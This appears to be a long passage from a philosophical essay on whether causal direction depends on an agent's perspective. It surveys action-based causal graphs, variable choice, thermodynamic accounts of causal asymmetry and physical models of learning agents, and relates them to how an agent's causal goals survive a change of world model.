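The same problem arises in ordinary life. Let W, E, S and O be the hours a woman spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. Since W + E + S + O = 24, she can't change one of them alone. If she exercises for an hour more and works for an hour less, we could call this an intervention on exercise or on work. Her intention might determine which it is, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that people often misunderstand their own motives. The effect of an extra hour of exercise on her health is not well defined until we know what that hour replaces.

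### Letting actions define the graph

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to reverse the order of definition. They start with a set of elementary actions, treat each as changing exactly one causal mechanism, and let these actions define the graph. For two variables, X causes Y if the set contains only these two types of action:

- actions that change P(X) and preserve P(Y | X)
- actions that preserve P(X) and change P(Y | X).

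With more variables, a graph is valid if each elementary action changes the distribution of only one variable given its parents.

They motivate this with a real experiment, in which a child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track and light barriers measure its speed further along. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not the speed that a ball reaches from a given position. Moving the light barriers changes the measured speed for each position without affecting where the child puts the ball. It would be much harder to change the distribution of speeds while preserving the distribution of starting positions given the speed, because this would require changing both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and matching the two changes exactly. The easy actions therefore give an arrow from position to speed, which agrees with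 common sense.

A set of actions usually supports only one arrow. If every combination of values of X and Y is possible, an action that changes P(X) to P′(X) and preserves P(Y | X) must change P(X | Y). If it preserved both conditional probabilities, P′(x)/P(x) would equal P′(y)/P(y) for all x and y, so the ratio would be constant. Because probabilities add up to 1, that constant would be 1, and the action would have changed nothing. Under a further mathematical condition, the action also changes P(Y), and then it can't be an elementary action for the arrow from Y to X.

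The proposal has odder consequences for an urn of red and blue balls. Suppose the agent's elementary actions are swapping a ball of either colour for one of the other, adding a red ball and removing a red ball. A swap changes both counts, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If red balls represent a raw material and blue balls the product made from it, the product causes the raw material. The swaps are symmetric between the two colours, and they count as interventions on the blue count only because the other actions add and remove red balls. An agent who could add and remove blue balls instead would draw the opposite arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia extend the example to a row of n colours, in which each swap replaces a ball with one of a neighbouring colour. Every arrow reverses if the agent can add and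 remove balls of the last colour instead of the first.

Not all of the examples depend on the agent. Suppose a rabbit keeper can change the number of rabbits, change the amount of food, or give the rabbits an appetiser. When food is plentiful, extra rabbits raise the total eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats, and the appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, extra rabbits reduce the amount per rabbit but leave the total unchanged, and more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit. Any keeper with these three actions would find the same reversal, so the example shows only that causal direction can depend on circumstances.

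Agreement about time doesn't always settle the direction of causation either. At a cigarette machine, a customer puts in money and then gets a packet, so each payment causes a sale. But by the definition, the number of packets the machine sells in a day causes the amount of money it takes in that day, even though each payment comes before its packet. Persuading some smokers not to buy reduces both, whereas a very small price rise increases the money without changing the number of packets.

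### Two agents at one box

The strongest case for dependence on the agent involves two agents who differ only in their elementary actions. Suppose a sealed box has two meters, X and Y. When nobody touches the box, the readings are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Iris can turn knobs 1 and 2, and Hugo can turn knobs 3 and 4. Half a turn has half the effect of a full one, turning a knob backwards has the opposite effect, and the effects of different knobs add up.

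| One turn of | Shift in X | Shift in Y | What changes on X→Y | What changes on Y→X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob 1 (Iris) | 1 | 0.5 | P(X) only | P(Y) and P(X given Y) |
| Knob 2 (Iris) | 0 | 1 | P(Y given X) only | P(Y) and P(X given Y) |
| Knob 3 (Hugo) | 0.5 | 1 | P(X) and P(Y given X) | P(Y) only |
| Knob 4 (Hugo) | 1 | 0 | P(X) and P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) only |

In the untouched box, the average of Y when X = x is 0.5x. One turn of knob 1 adds 1 to X and 0.5 to Y, so this average becomes 0.5(x − 1) + 0.5, which is still 0.5x. But the average of X when Y = y changes from 0.5y to 0.5(y − 0.5) + 1 = 0.5y + 0.75.

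Iris concludes that X causes Y because each of her knobs would then change only one mechanism, whereas it would change two if Y caused X. Hugo finds the reverse and concludes that Y causes X.

To Iris, Hugo's knobs are combinations of hers. One turn of knob 3 does the same as half a turn of knob 1 and three quarters of a turn of knob 2. One turn of knob 4 does the same as one turn of knob 1 and half a backward turn of knob 2. Each of them can therefore predict exactly what the other's knobs do to the meters. But they disagree about what happens to Y when somebody raises X by 1 and changes nothing else. Iris says that Y rises by 0.5, Hugo says that it stays the same, and each of them has a knob that does what they describe.

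If Iris and Hugo both want Y to respond to X, as the tank's owner wants the gauge to respond to the water, Iris will keep this box and Hugo will want to replace it. De Blanc's procedure doesn't raise this difficulty, because it assumes a fixed set of actions.

Jørgensen and colleagues construct a similar case with two yes-or-no variables that agree 60% of the time. Each of the four available actions changes both variables' mechanisms at once if Z₁ causes Z₂, but only one mechanism if Z₂ causes Z₁. Someone who assumes that every action intervenes on a single variable will therefore find that experiments refute the model in which Z₁ causes Z₂ and support the other. Jørgensen and colleagues describe these actions as fine-tuned to mimic single interventions, which is how they look to someone who starts from the model in which Z₁ causes Z₂. Hugo's and Iris's knobs look fine-tuned to each other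 in the same way, and by exactly the same amounts.

Iris and Hugo are better evidence for step 4 than agents with opposite directions of time, because they could stand in front of the same box and talk. But their disagreement is also easier to resolve. Once each says which knobs count as changing one thing, Iris can accept that Y causes X relative to knobs 3 and 4, and Hugo can accept that X causes Y relative to knobs 1 and 2.

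### Connecting the box to its surroundings

Arrows like these may seem to be mere bookkeeping. Janzing and Garrido Mejia defend them by showing that they fit into a larger graph with more ordinary causes. Suppose a thermostat outside the box turns knob 1, and an unrelated timer turns knob 2. Iris's graph then becomes

thermostat → X → Y ← timer.

The causal Markov condition implies that the timer's setting is no evidence about X, and that the thermostat's setting is no further evidence about Y once we know X. Both are true of this box. If we drew the arrow from Y to X instead, we would need arrows from each device to both meters.

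In general, the combined graph satisfies the Markov condition if it contains no loops and the remaining sources of randomness are independent, even when the variables in the box affect things outside it. So Iris's arrow helps to summarise how the box behaves as part of a larger system. But if the thermostat and the timer turned knobs 3 and 4, Hugo's arrow would give the simpler graph. The general result justifies each graph for the actions that define it, without favouring either set of actions.

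Janzing and Garrido Mejia also prove that an elementary action, which changes one mechanism in a model, still changes at most one after we drop some variables, provided that no dropped variable was a common cause of two that remain. This matters because dropping variables moves the boundary between the system and the agent, and the location of that boundary is often arbitrary.

Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition requires an elementary action for every variable. Suppose a doctor knows how a treatment and a patient's background together affect recovery. The available actions can change who gets the treatment, but not patients' backgrounds or how recovery depends on background and treatment. The doctor's graph therefore fails the definition, even though the model can predict the results of a new treatment policy because those mechanisms stay the same. The objection seems right,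 and it resembles the agency theory's problem with earthquakes.

### Describing the same system with other variables

Iris and Hugo use the same variables, but in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers what happens when agents don't. Two particles lie on a line at positions p and q, which are independent, and each stays where it is unless something moves it. We could also describe their positions by two sums, S = 2p + q and T = p + 2q. The sums contain the same information, because we can calculate p and q from them.

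Suppose p = 2 and q = 3, so that S = 7 and T = 8. Moving only the first particle, from 2 to 0, changes S to 3 and T to 6. An intervention on one variable in the original description therefore changes both variables in the new one. Likewise, reducing S from 7 to 4 while keeping T at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

The sums also violate the usual form of the causal Markov condition. If p and q are independent and standard normal, S and T have a correlation of 0.8. But neither sum causes the other, and p and q aren't common causes of them, since S and T are another way of describing the same positions. The condition still can't identify p and q as the right variables, because p + q and p − q are independent too. Spirtes notes that for linear systems with normal distributions, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the condition.

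In another of his examples, A causes B, with B equal to 3A plus some noise. If we instead describe this system by the variables 2A + B and A + 2B, the graph for its equilibrium has arrows in both directions, so an acyclic graph becomes cyclic.

Woodward responds to such worries by saying that once we fix the variables, it is an "objective" matter whether and how they are causally related (quoted in Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021, *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*). On this view, someone who talks about p and q doesn't contradict someone who talks about S and T, because they are answering different questions.

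The reply works for Spirtes's particles but not for Iris and Hugo, who have already chosen the same variables. Total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, is also a problem for it. In a stylised model that Jørgensen and colleagues use, raising total cholesterol by one unit increases a score for heart disease by 2 if the extra is all LDL and reduces it by 1 if the extra is all HDL. Observation alone would suggest an increase of 0.5. Choosing total cholesterol as the variable doesn't determine which of these is its effect.

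Woodward could answer that we also need to fix what counts as an intervention, and that this too is a matter of fact. If Iris opened the box, she might find a wire from X to Y and a linkage from knob 3 to each meter. Hugo would then have been wrong to treat knob 3 as an intervention on Y alone. But opening the box doesn't always settle which variable is the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a system in which X is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y is the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Y₁ copies X₁, while X₂ copies Y₂. Raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, and raising Y₁ by 2 raises only the average Y. An agent who can reach only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that X causes Y, while one who can reach only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude that Y causes X. Both agents can look inside and agree about each of the four parts, and there is no further fact about which average is the cause.

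So the reply often only moves the dependence. Evans and colleagues accept that causal relations are a matter of fact relative to a system and a level of detail, but they argue that an agent chooses these partly according to what it can detect and manipulate. Scientists do seem to choose according to the means they have. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of available measurements and modelling techniques. Woodward (2015), however, assumes in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. If good criteria don't depend on the agent, total cholesterol and the two averages may just be bad variables. A similar answer for Iris and Hugo would need a reason to prefer one pair of knobs.

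### What could favour one set of actions

Locality is one possible reason to favour p and q over S and T. Somebody can change p by pushing one particle, but changing S while keeping T the same requires matching changes in two places at once, and no signal could travel between the particles fast enough to coordinate the changes reliably. The same reasoning should also apply to a tank and a gauge in different places.

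Spirtes doubts that it works in general. Causal models predict the results of a coordinated change even if the change happens by luck. Many important quantities also don't occupy separate places. Inflation and gross domestic product, for instance, both belong to the whole economy. Jørgensen and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as an exception where the elementary interventions are clear, because the network's connections form a causal graph and setting one neuron's activation is unambiguous.

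Janzing and Garrido Mejia's proposal rests on the idea that elementary actions are simple. But Iris and Hugo each need two of their own knobs to reproduce one of the other's, so we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't start from either agent's actions. Which actions count as simple can then depend on the measure we choose.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a person who chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions bring a reward, and the nearest one brings a penalty. When the person chooses at random, going left brings a reward two times out of three. A model in which the side causes the reward predicts the same rate when somebody makes the person go left. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick any left-hand position at random, but wrong if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps,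 because the person then always ends up at the penalty.

Physics might supply a measure that doesn't depend on the agent. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that researchers in quantum computing count an operation as elementary if known physical interactions can carry it out. But it is hard to see how to apply this to economic policies. *Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's result to linear models in general and explores how far the possibility of intervening or a preference for simpler causal systems can help us choose among equivalent sets of variables.

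The independence of mechanisms offers a more direct test, because it can show up in the data. Suppose random jolts produce all the variation in a box like Iris and Hugo's. Each jolt has the same effect as turning both knobs once, with a separate coin toss for each knob deciding whether the turn is forwards or backwards. The readings (X, Y) are then equally likely to be (1, 1.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) or (−1, −1.5). If we subtract 0.5X from Y, the remainder is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever X is. So the data fit a linear model in which X causes Y and an independent disturbance also affects Y. They don't fit such a model with the arrow reversed, because each value of Y occurs with only one value of X, so no independent disturbance could be varying X.

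LiNGAM, a standard method for finding linear causal models in data that aren't normally distributed, relies on asymmetries like this. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that LiNGAM also recovers the arrow from blue to red in their urn when independent coin tosses control the actions. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) uses a related technique to detect badly defined variables.

The test can't distinguish the two arrows for the original box, because the box's readings are normally distributed and fit both equally well. Where the test does work, it gives Hugo a reason to adopt Iris's arrow that doesn't depend on which knobs either of them can reach, since he could find the same pattern in old meter records. He could still raise X without changing Y by turning knob 4.

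## What in the physical world supports interventions

Hugo could learn something about the box from old meter readings only because separate coin tosses had controlled the jolts. If everything were correlated with everything else, no one could learn what affects what, either from readings or by turning knobs. Several physicists and philosophers have tried to explain why we can find causes in our world, and why we can use them in only one direction of time. An explanation that did without the agent altogether would refute step 3 of the argument from perspective. One that explained the agent's standpoint would leave step 3 intact, but it might weaken step 4 by showing that agents with conflicting standpoints can't exist side by side.

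### A low-entropy past

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer start from statistical mechanics, which explains how large systems behave by the motions of their particles. The exact position and velocity of every particle make up a system's microstate. Its macrostate consists of the features we can observe, such as temperature, and many microstates share each macrostate. As Ismael sets it out, Albert's account has three principles:

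- Newton's laws of motion, which work equally well in both directions of time
- a statistical postulate, which gives the probability of each microstate when we know only the macrostate
- the Past Hypothesis, which is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

A box with ten molecules shows why the third principle is necessary. Every second, one molecule chosen at random crosses to the other half of the box. If seven are on the left now, there will be six on the left a second from now with probability 0.7, so the gas will probably spread out. But if every arrangement of the molecules is equally probable to begin with, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.7 that there were six on the left a second ago, which implies that the gas was probably more spread out in the past too. If we add that all ten molecules were on the left three seconds ago, the number on the left must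 have gone from ten to nine to eight to seven, so it was eight a second ago. The probability that it will be six a second from now is still 0.7. Fernandes describes the same correction for a real gas in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*.

Albert also uses the Past Hypothesis to explain why we have records of the past but not of the future. A record is a present state that gives reliable evidence about another time, even to someone who doesn't know what happened in between. A footprint is a record of a walk, provided that the sand was smooth beforehand. We may know that it was smooth because the tide had just gone out, but this relies on a belief about a still earlier time. Albert ends the regress with the low-entropy beginning of the universe. There is no comparable constraint on its end that would let a present state serve as a record of the future.

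Loewer applies these ideas to decisions. Suppose the owner of the water tank is deciding at noon whether to open a valve. We hold the macrostate of the world at noon fixed and vary only the microstate of her brain. One microstate leads her nerves and muscles to open the valve, and the tank is full by evening, while another leads her to walk away, and the tank stays empty. If we run the laws backwards, the two microstates also have different microscopic pasts, but both are compatible with the same records and the same low-entropy beginning. Their macroscopic pasts are therefore almost certainly alike, including the morning's gauge reading. So a small difference in her brain at noon can make a large difference to the world later, but almost certainly not earlier.

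Fernandes objects that this account doesn't justify what it holds fixed. Varying only the owner's brain rules out correlations between changes in her brain and changes in her surroundings, and we need a reason to exclude them. Albert's own version holds the initial macrostate fixed but not the present one, and it relies on what he calls a "fiction of agency". Fernandes thinks neither version shows why someone making a decision should care about these particular suppositions.

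The objection seems fair, but it doesn't change the physical fact that the universe began in a low-entropy state, which holds no matter who is deciding. The account explains two parts of the agent's standpoint: why a creature with a brain can know more about the past than the future, and why it has more control over the future than the past. The account still depends on an agent, because the change we imagine is to a decision in the brain.

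### A stone in a pond

In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2022) starts with an event that needs no brain, a stone falling into a calm pond and sending out rings. If we remove the stone and hold the pond's earlier history fixed, the surface stays calm. If we remove the stone and hold the later history fixed, the rings still appear, so the water must have been moving beforehand in an intricate way that happened to produce them. Both histories obey the laws of mechanics, but the second seems absurd to us because ponds settle down when nothing disturbs them.

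Rovelli explains this by the difference in energy between the stone and the water. A ten-gram stone that falls one metre hits the water with about 0.1 joules. That is more than 10¹⁹ times kT, which is roughly the thermal energy of a single molecule (T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant). The energy goes into waves and then spreads among the molecules as heat. The waves form as this earlier imbalance evens out, so they come after the stone's arrival.

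Without an entropy gradient, the asymmetry disappears. A stone that brought only about kT of energy would have no detectable effect, because the water's molecules already move with that much energy. If we describe only the exact motions of two colliding particles, nothing distinguishes the velocities before the collision from those after it. We still say the collision caused the later velocities. Rovelli attributes this to our own direction in time, which also comes from the entropy gradient, because remembering and choosing both depend on that gradient.

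In an earlier paper, Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, he worked out what a choice costs. Choosing among N options turns one macroscopic past into one of N possible macroscopic futures. Afterwards, anyone who looks can learn log₂ N bits of information that no earlier macroscopic fact contained, and Rovelli argues that entropy must grow by at least that amount. His model of an agent is just a warm body that now and then passes some heat Q to one of N cooler objects. If the body's temperature is Tₐ and that of the objects is T_w, entropy grows by

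Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ.

A body at the same temperature as its surroundings can't choose anything. For a body at 37°C in a room at 20°C, a choice between two options requires about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. This amount is tiny, but entropy has to grow, so the options always branch towards the future.

Rovelli also offers a general proof. Causation has a direction in time, and the entropy gradient is the only physical source of such a direction, so causation must get its direction from the gradient. Someone who accepts Frisch's basic causal arrow would reject the second premise. The pond example is more persuasive because it shows in detail how the gradient gives causation its direction.

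Rovelli's account doesn't require human agents. A meteorite that hits the moon counts as intervening on the moon's surface, because an intervening agent can be any system whose history we leave out of the description. If we included the meteorite's path, its impact would be one more event within the system. So although Rovelli derives the direction of causation from physics, the boundary between the system and whatever intervenes on it still depends on what the person describing them chooses to leave out.

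### Deciding on one thing for the sake of another

Fernandes puts deliberation back at the centre. On this account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when three conditions hold:

- The agent's deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
- The agent's evidence leaves open which option she will decide on.
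- Her evidence also leaves open whether B is the case.

Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings, and Tamsin takes her umbrella exactly when she sees rain. On an ordinary morning, her taking it is a sure sign of rain, but she can't make it rain by taking it. If she has looked out of the window, she already knows whether it is raining, which violates the third condition. If she hasn't looked, she can't follow her habit, and the chance of rain is 30% whatever she decides. Her decision to take it is still good evidence that she will stay dry, so by Fernandes's test taking the umbrella causes her to stay dry and doesn't cause rain.

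A harder case resembles Coco and the chocolate. Gina has a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Fernandes argues that the desire is already part of Gina's evidence, so her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about the gene. Price's treatment of Coco depended on how things look to the person deciding, whereas Fernandes relies on the evidence people have, whether or not they recognise what it is evidence for. Tamsin's housemate Tod can also use her decision as evidence, without imagining himself in her place.

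Fernandes then traces causal direction back to physics. People can't properly deliberate about a decision they already know they will make. We remember our past decisions but have nothing like memories of future ones, so we deliberate before we decide. Memories are records, and Fernandes uses Albert's explanation of records, which relies on the Past Hypothesis.

No one can control volcanoes or the early universe, so for these cases Fernandes imagines a non-physical agent whose decisions settle a state without otherwise disturbing anything. We normally imagine that this agent has the same orientation in time as we do. Fernandes allows that in a simple world without our asymmetries there may be no reason to prefer that orientation, so Ann and Ben's disagreement about the card remains unresolved.

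The account is weakest where people don't know what influences their decisions. If the gene influenced Gina's decisions through a process she couldn't detect, her decision could be evidence about the gene even when her deliberation was proper. Smoking would then count as a cause of having the gene. Fernandes replies that the states behind our decisions are plausibly accessible to us, and that the definition can tolerate some exceptions. That may be optimistic, given how often people misunderstand their own motives. Still, the account shows how an agent can appear in the definition of a cause without determining what causes what. Fernandes suggests that physical chances determine what a decision is evidence for, and these chances are the same for every agent.

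### What makes causes discoverable

An agent with the right orientation in time still needs a world in which experiments work. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward ask which features of the world make this possible, and compare them to the fact that light usually comes from above. Human vision relies on that fact to infer an object's shape from its shading, and would often misjudge shapes in a world lit from below.

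One feature that supports interventions is statistical independence. Many things have almost nothing to do with one another, which is why a coin toss can assign patients to a treatment without regard to their health. If every pair of variables stayed correlated whatever else we held fixed, the causal Markov condition would allow only graphs with an arrow between every pair, and we would learn almost nothing from it.

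This independence exists partly because forces weaken with distance. Large objects are also usually electrically neutral, and gravity between them is very weak. A 70-kilogram person sitting a metre from a coffee cup pulls on it about two billion times less strongly than the earth does. Correlations that do arise often fade. Two gas molecules have correlated velocities just after they collide, but they soon lose this correlation as each hits other molecules.

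Another feature is that interventions are possible. In a superdeterministic world, a hidden common cause would determine both the experimenter's choices and the results, so no experiment would show what it seemed to show. Our world doesn't appear to be like that. Some interventions also occur naturally. For example, medical researchers use the random inheritance of genes as if it were a randomised trial.

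Weinberger and colleagues illustrate how a physical set-up can also determine causal direction. The pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas obey PV = kT, where k is a constant for the sample. This equation doesn't distinguish causes from effects. If a rigid box fixes the volume and a large bath of water fixes the temperature, the pressure is the effect. If we put the gas under a weighted piston instead, the weight fixes the pressure, and the volume becomes an effect. The causal order depends on the apparatus, but any two people looking at the same apparatus should agree on that order.

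Many systems are also modular, meaning that we can change one of their mechanisms without changing the rest. Heating one of two connected springs changes its stiffness but not the other's. Geneticists rely on modularity when they disable a gene and assume that the rest of the network won't reorganise. Natural selection may explain why modularity is common in living things, but it doesn't explain the modularity of springs.

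A related feature is the independence of mechanisms, which let Hugo learn something from old readings. Weinberger and colleagues connect it with the assumption in physics that initial conditions can vary while the laws stay the same. Methods based on it performed well above chance when researchers tested them on pairs of variables whose causal direction they already knew, such as altitude and temperature.

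The last feature is realization independence, which a large-scale relationship has if it holds across many different small-scale states. Nearly all the microstates of a gas at a given volume and temperature produce the same pressure. If we had to know the state of a bulldozer's quarks to predict what it would do, a science of bulldozers would be impossible.

Realization independence gives us an observer-independent reason to reject some variables. Total cholesterol lacks it, and so do the two averages in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's system, because the effect of raising any of them depends on which component one raises. Even the voltage X in Iris and Hugo's box lacks it once we consider all four knobs, since raising X by 1 can raise Y by 0.5 or leave it unchanged. By this standard, Iris and Hugo should both stop drawing arrows and look for better variables, whereas on Janzing and Garrido Mejia's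 definition each of them already has a correct graph.

Weinberger and colleagues don't limit interventions to what humans can do. They think it makes sense, for example, to ask how changing the mass of a quark would affect the mass of a proton. But they don't claim to have removed the describer from their account, since whether variables are independent can depend on how finely we describe them and where we divide a system from its surroundings. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend very slightly on where the drinker sits, while the position of the cup on the desk does not. An agent can choose the level of detail, but not whether the variables at that level are independent.

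They also argue that claims about interventions usually survive changes of theory. Someone can claim that taking aspirin relieves headaches without committing to any view of what aspirin is made of or how it works, so new chemistry is very unlikely to overturn the claim. There are exceptions. Physicists who experimented with cathode rays before Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, for example, couldn't have known to control for X-rays. But the general point is encouraging for an agent that replaces its world model. If the gauge responds to the tank's level in the old model, it should still do so in the new one, provided the new model has some way to pick out the tank and the gauge.

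Where these features are missing, Weinberger and colleagues think we shouldn't trust our causal concepts. General relativity may be a real example. Describing matter already requires some of the geometry of spacetime, so it is unclear what changing the matter alone would mean, and therefore whether we can say that matter causes the geometry. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward apply the same caution to philosophers' thought experiments about worlds very different from ours. We developed our ways of judging causes to suit this world, and they may not work in others.

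This is a good reason not to conclude much from the card, which has no surroundings and only two colours to compare. It is less convincing as an answer to Price's reversed agents, because their home region might have all the same features in reverse time order.

### A machine that learns what it can do

Price's perspectivalism depends on what a deliberating agent can know and control, and a physicist might ask what such an agent has to be made of. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, answer with a theoretical model of a machine that acts, observes and learns. Evans and colleagues later used the same model to defend Price. Both papers rely on physical theory and simple calculations rather than experiments with such a machine.

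1. An energy source, such as a battery, keeps the machine out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Its parts constantly lose heat, so without this supply they would stop working.
2. An actuator waits in a high-energy state. When something inside the machine triggers it, it drops to a lower state and does work on the world outside. The machine's memory stores a record of the action.
3. A sensor waits in a low-energy state until something outside does work on it and pushes it into a higher one. The memory stores a record of this too.
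4. A learning machine takes a copy of the action record and predicts what the sensor will record. It compares the prediction with the actual record and adjusts itself to reduce the error.
5. The energy source returns the sensor and the actuator to their waiting states, and the cycle starts again.

In Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest example, the machine fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back, and fast ones go over the top. If each returning particle counts as a reward, the machine learns to fire slow ones. An observer who can't read its memory notices only that it now gives off less energy.

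They also consider how much experience a machine needs. Suppose it has two switches, and a light comes on when exactly one of them is on. There are 16 possible rules for how two switches could control a light. A standard result in learning theory is that if a rule fits N trials, where

N ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16),

then with probability at least 1 − δ it will be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time. To be 99% sure of a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time, the machine needs 148 trials. Noise in the switches or the sensor would slow it down.

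The machine's direction in time comes from how it uses energy. Reversing time in the equations for its parts turns sensors into actuators and vice versa. Learning also has a direction, because as the machine's predictions improve, the entropy of its output falls, so it must give off heat and raise the entropy of its surroundings. Evans and colleagues conclude that the machine can act only on its future and learn only about its past, where the future is the direction in which it dissipates energy. If it uses its records to choose its next action, its deliberation must run in the same direction.

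They also conclude that agents under the same constraints will agree about causes. Machines with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning machines should reach the same causal model of a system, within some margin of error, even though no two have the same records. Evans and colleagues call such a group a perspective. They add that all agents in a region with one consistent entropy gradient share a causal perspective, while agents in regions with opposite gradients might disagree.

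The first conclusion is not very surprising, since similar machines that study the same thing ought to learn the same thing. The claim about regions goes further than the model supports. A shared gradient gives agents a shared direction in time, but they can still draw opposite arrows, as Iris and Hugo do. Evans and colleagues themselves hold that a perspective also depends on what an agent can move and detect. A machine that could only emit and detect light, for instance, would miss everything that light doesn't reveal.

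Milburn and Shrapnel make a stronger claim, that causal relations are relations between the records inside the machine. This makes causation perspectival almost by definition. But the machine that fires particles succeeds because there is a hill in front of it, and another machine with completely different records would have to learn about the same hill. The model is more convincing as an explanation of how an agent acquires a standpoint. Milburn and Shrapnel admit, after a comment from Price, that even this explanation is incomplete. The machine can learn by acting at random, and random actions are hardly under its control.

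### Whether physics needs the agent's help

Ismael calls our sense that we can affect the future but not the past the practical arrow. In a passage that Price quotes, she describes it as "just the flip side of the epistemic arrow", the fact that we know much more about the past than about the future. Someone walking across a beach can expect to leave footprints, because footprints are records of walking. In general, the changes an action makes are the records it leaves, which come after it. An intelligent agent learns what to expect from its actions and chooses accordingly. Ismael says that this explanation assumes only the entropy gradient and creatures that use what they know.

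Price accepts this as an explanation of how we affect the future. But he thinks we can't explain why we don't affect the past without mentioning that we deliberate before we act, which his doughnut example was meant to show. Price also points out that a mere observer could form every expectation Ismael describes, including those about its own body, without using them to make a choice. So her explanation already assumes that we are agents.

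Fernandes's account suggests how to settle this. Price is right that the explanation must mention when we deliberate, because otherwise it couldn't show why Tamsin's decision is no evidence of rain when she hasn't looked outside. But Fernandes derives the order of deliberation and decision from the existence of records, and Evans and colleagues derive it from dissipation. Price also says that our direction in time no doubt reflects the thermodynamic asymmetry we depend on. The agent's asymmetry is therefore a necessary step in the explanation, but not a source of direction separate from the entropy gradient. Price and Ismael also agree about which actions are worth trying.

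### Agents built under one gradient

Step 4 requires that agents have different standpoints and that no further fact makes one of them right. In a region with a single entropy gradient, these accounts make it very unlikely that two agents will differ about the direction of causation. Suppose an engineer tried to build an agent like Ben next to the water tank. Its battery would have to run down in Ben's direction of time, so in ours it would charge itself from the warmth of the room. The probability that a single joule of heat would gather in this way is about e^(−2.5 × 10²⁰). Its memory would also have to contain records of our future, and we have no reason to expect the low-entropy state that would make such records possible. Better engineering wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the state of the surroundings.

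Agents in other regions still matter if a canonical target has to suit every possible agent. But value translation often takes place within a single agent, whose sensors, battery and surroundings stay the same when it changes its world model. Learning quantum mechanics, for example, doesn't reverse the agent's orientation in time, so its new model can use the same causal direction that its old goals assumed.

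The entropy gradient is much less help in deciding which variables and actions an agent should use. The features that Weinberger and colleagues describe are more useful here, because they give all agents a reason to avoid variables whose effects depend on how one changes them. Weinberger and colleagues also think that agents can generally intervene locally, without carefully matching changes in several places. This adds to the case for describing Spirtes's two particles by their separate positions.

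Step 4 therefore still has some force when two descriptions have these features equally well. If neither has them, there may be no causal fact for either agent to get right, in which case the goal is defective. For example, an agent told to protect somebody's heart by lowering total cholesterol would need to find out which kind of cholesterol was meant before it changed its world model.

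## Whether dependence on a perspective makes causation subjective

A goal that mentions causes may be clear and still depend on somebody's standpoint. Because of this dependence, many people would call causation subjective, or an artifact of the agent's viewpoint. "Artifact" can mean several things, and in some of these senses interventional structure can still serve as a canonical target.

### What "artifact" can mean

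Someone who calls causation an artifact of our viewpoint might be making any of these claims:

- The concept arose from our needs, as the concept of a weed arose from gardening.
- What the concept applies to varies with the user, as it does with "foreigner".
- Nothing in the world answers to the concept, as nothing answers to "caloric".
- We can apply the concept however we like, as children do when they decide which toy is king.

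Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that causal concepts arose from our needs. Woodward thinks we developed them because we can often manipulate one thing by manipulating another, though he denies that this makes agency part of what causation is. DeWitt also gives human concerns a role while treating the causal relation as objective.

There is less agreement about whether the concept applies differently for different users. Menzies and Price's 1993 theory implies that it doesn't, since it holds that agents with different powers would recognise the same causal relations. Price now thinks it does, because agents like Ben, who remembers what we call the future, would apply it differently. On Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition, its application also varies between agents with different elementary actions.

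Eagle comes closest to holding that nothing in the world corresponds to causal concepts, but also thinks we can't do without them in practice. Price rejects the claim that nothing corresponds to them. He thinks causes are as real as foreigners, who exist even though who counts as a foreigner depends on one's perspective.

Nobody in this debate thinks we can apply causal concepts however we like, not even Dong. In *The Ontology of Causation*, Dong holds that we choose a causal framework (a vocabulary and rules for making causal claims) for practical reasons, and that no framework is the true one. But once researchers adopt a framework with variables for smoking and lung cancer, only evidence can settle whether one causes the other. The choice of framework isn't arbitrary either, since some frameworks give doctors better control over public health than others.

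The argument from perspective relies on variation between users. A concept's origin does not prevent its use in a canonical target, because people also needed the concept of temperature before they had it. If nothing in the world corresponded to causal claims, interventional structure would fail as a target whether or not agents differed, so steps 3 and 4 would be unnecessary.

### Three ways to depend on the user

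Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, distinguishes three ways in which a concept can depend on the people who use it.

- In **pragmatic dependence**, we can state what makes a claim true without mentioning users, but we have to mention them to explain why this concept matters to anyone. One of her examples is water. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a world where a different compound, XYZ, looks and tastes like water and plays the same part in people's lives. Most philosophers respond that XYZ isn't water, even if the people there call it that.
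- In **implicit relativisation**, the context supplies something that the sentence leaves out. "The shop is nearby" is true or false only relative to a place, usually the speaker's.
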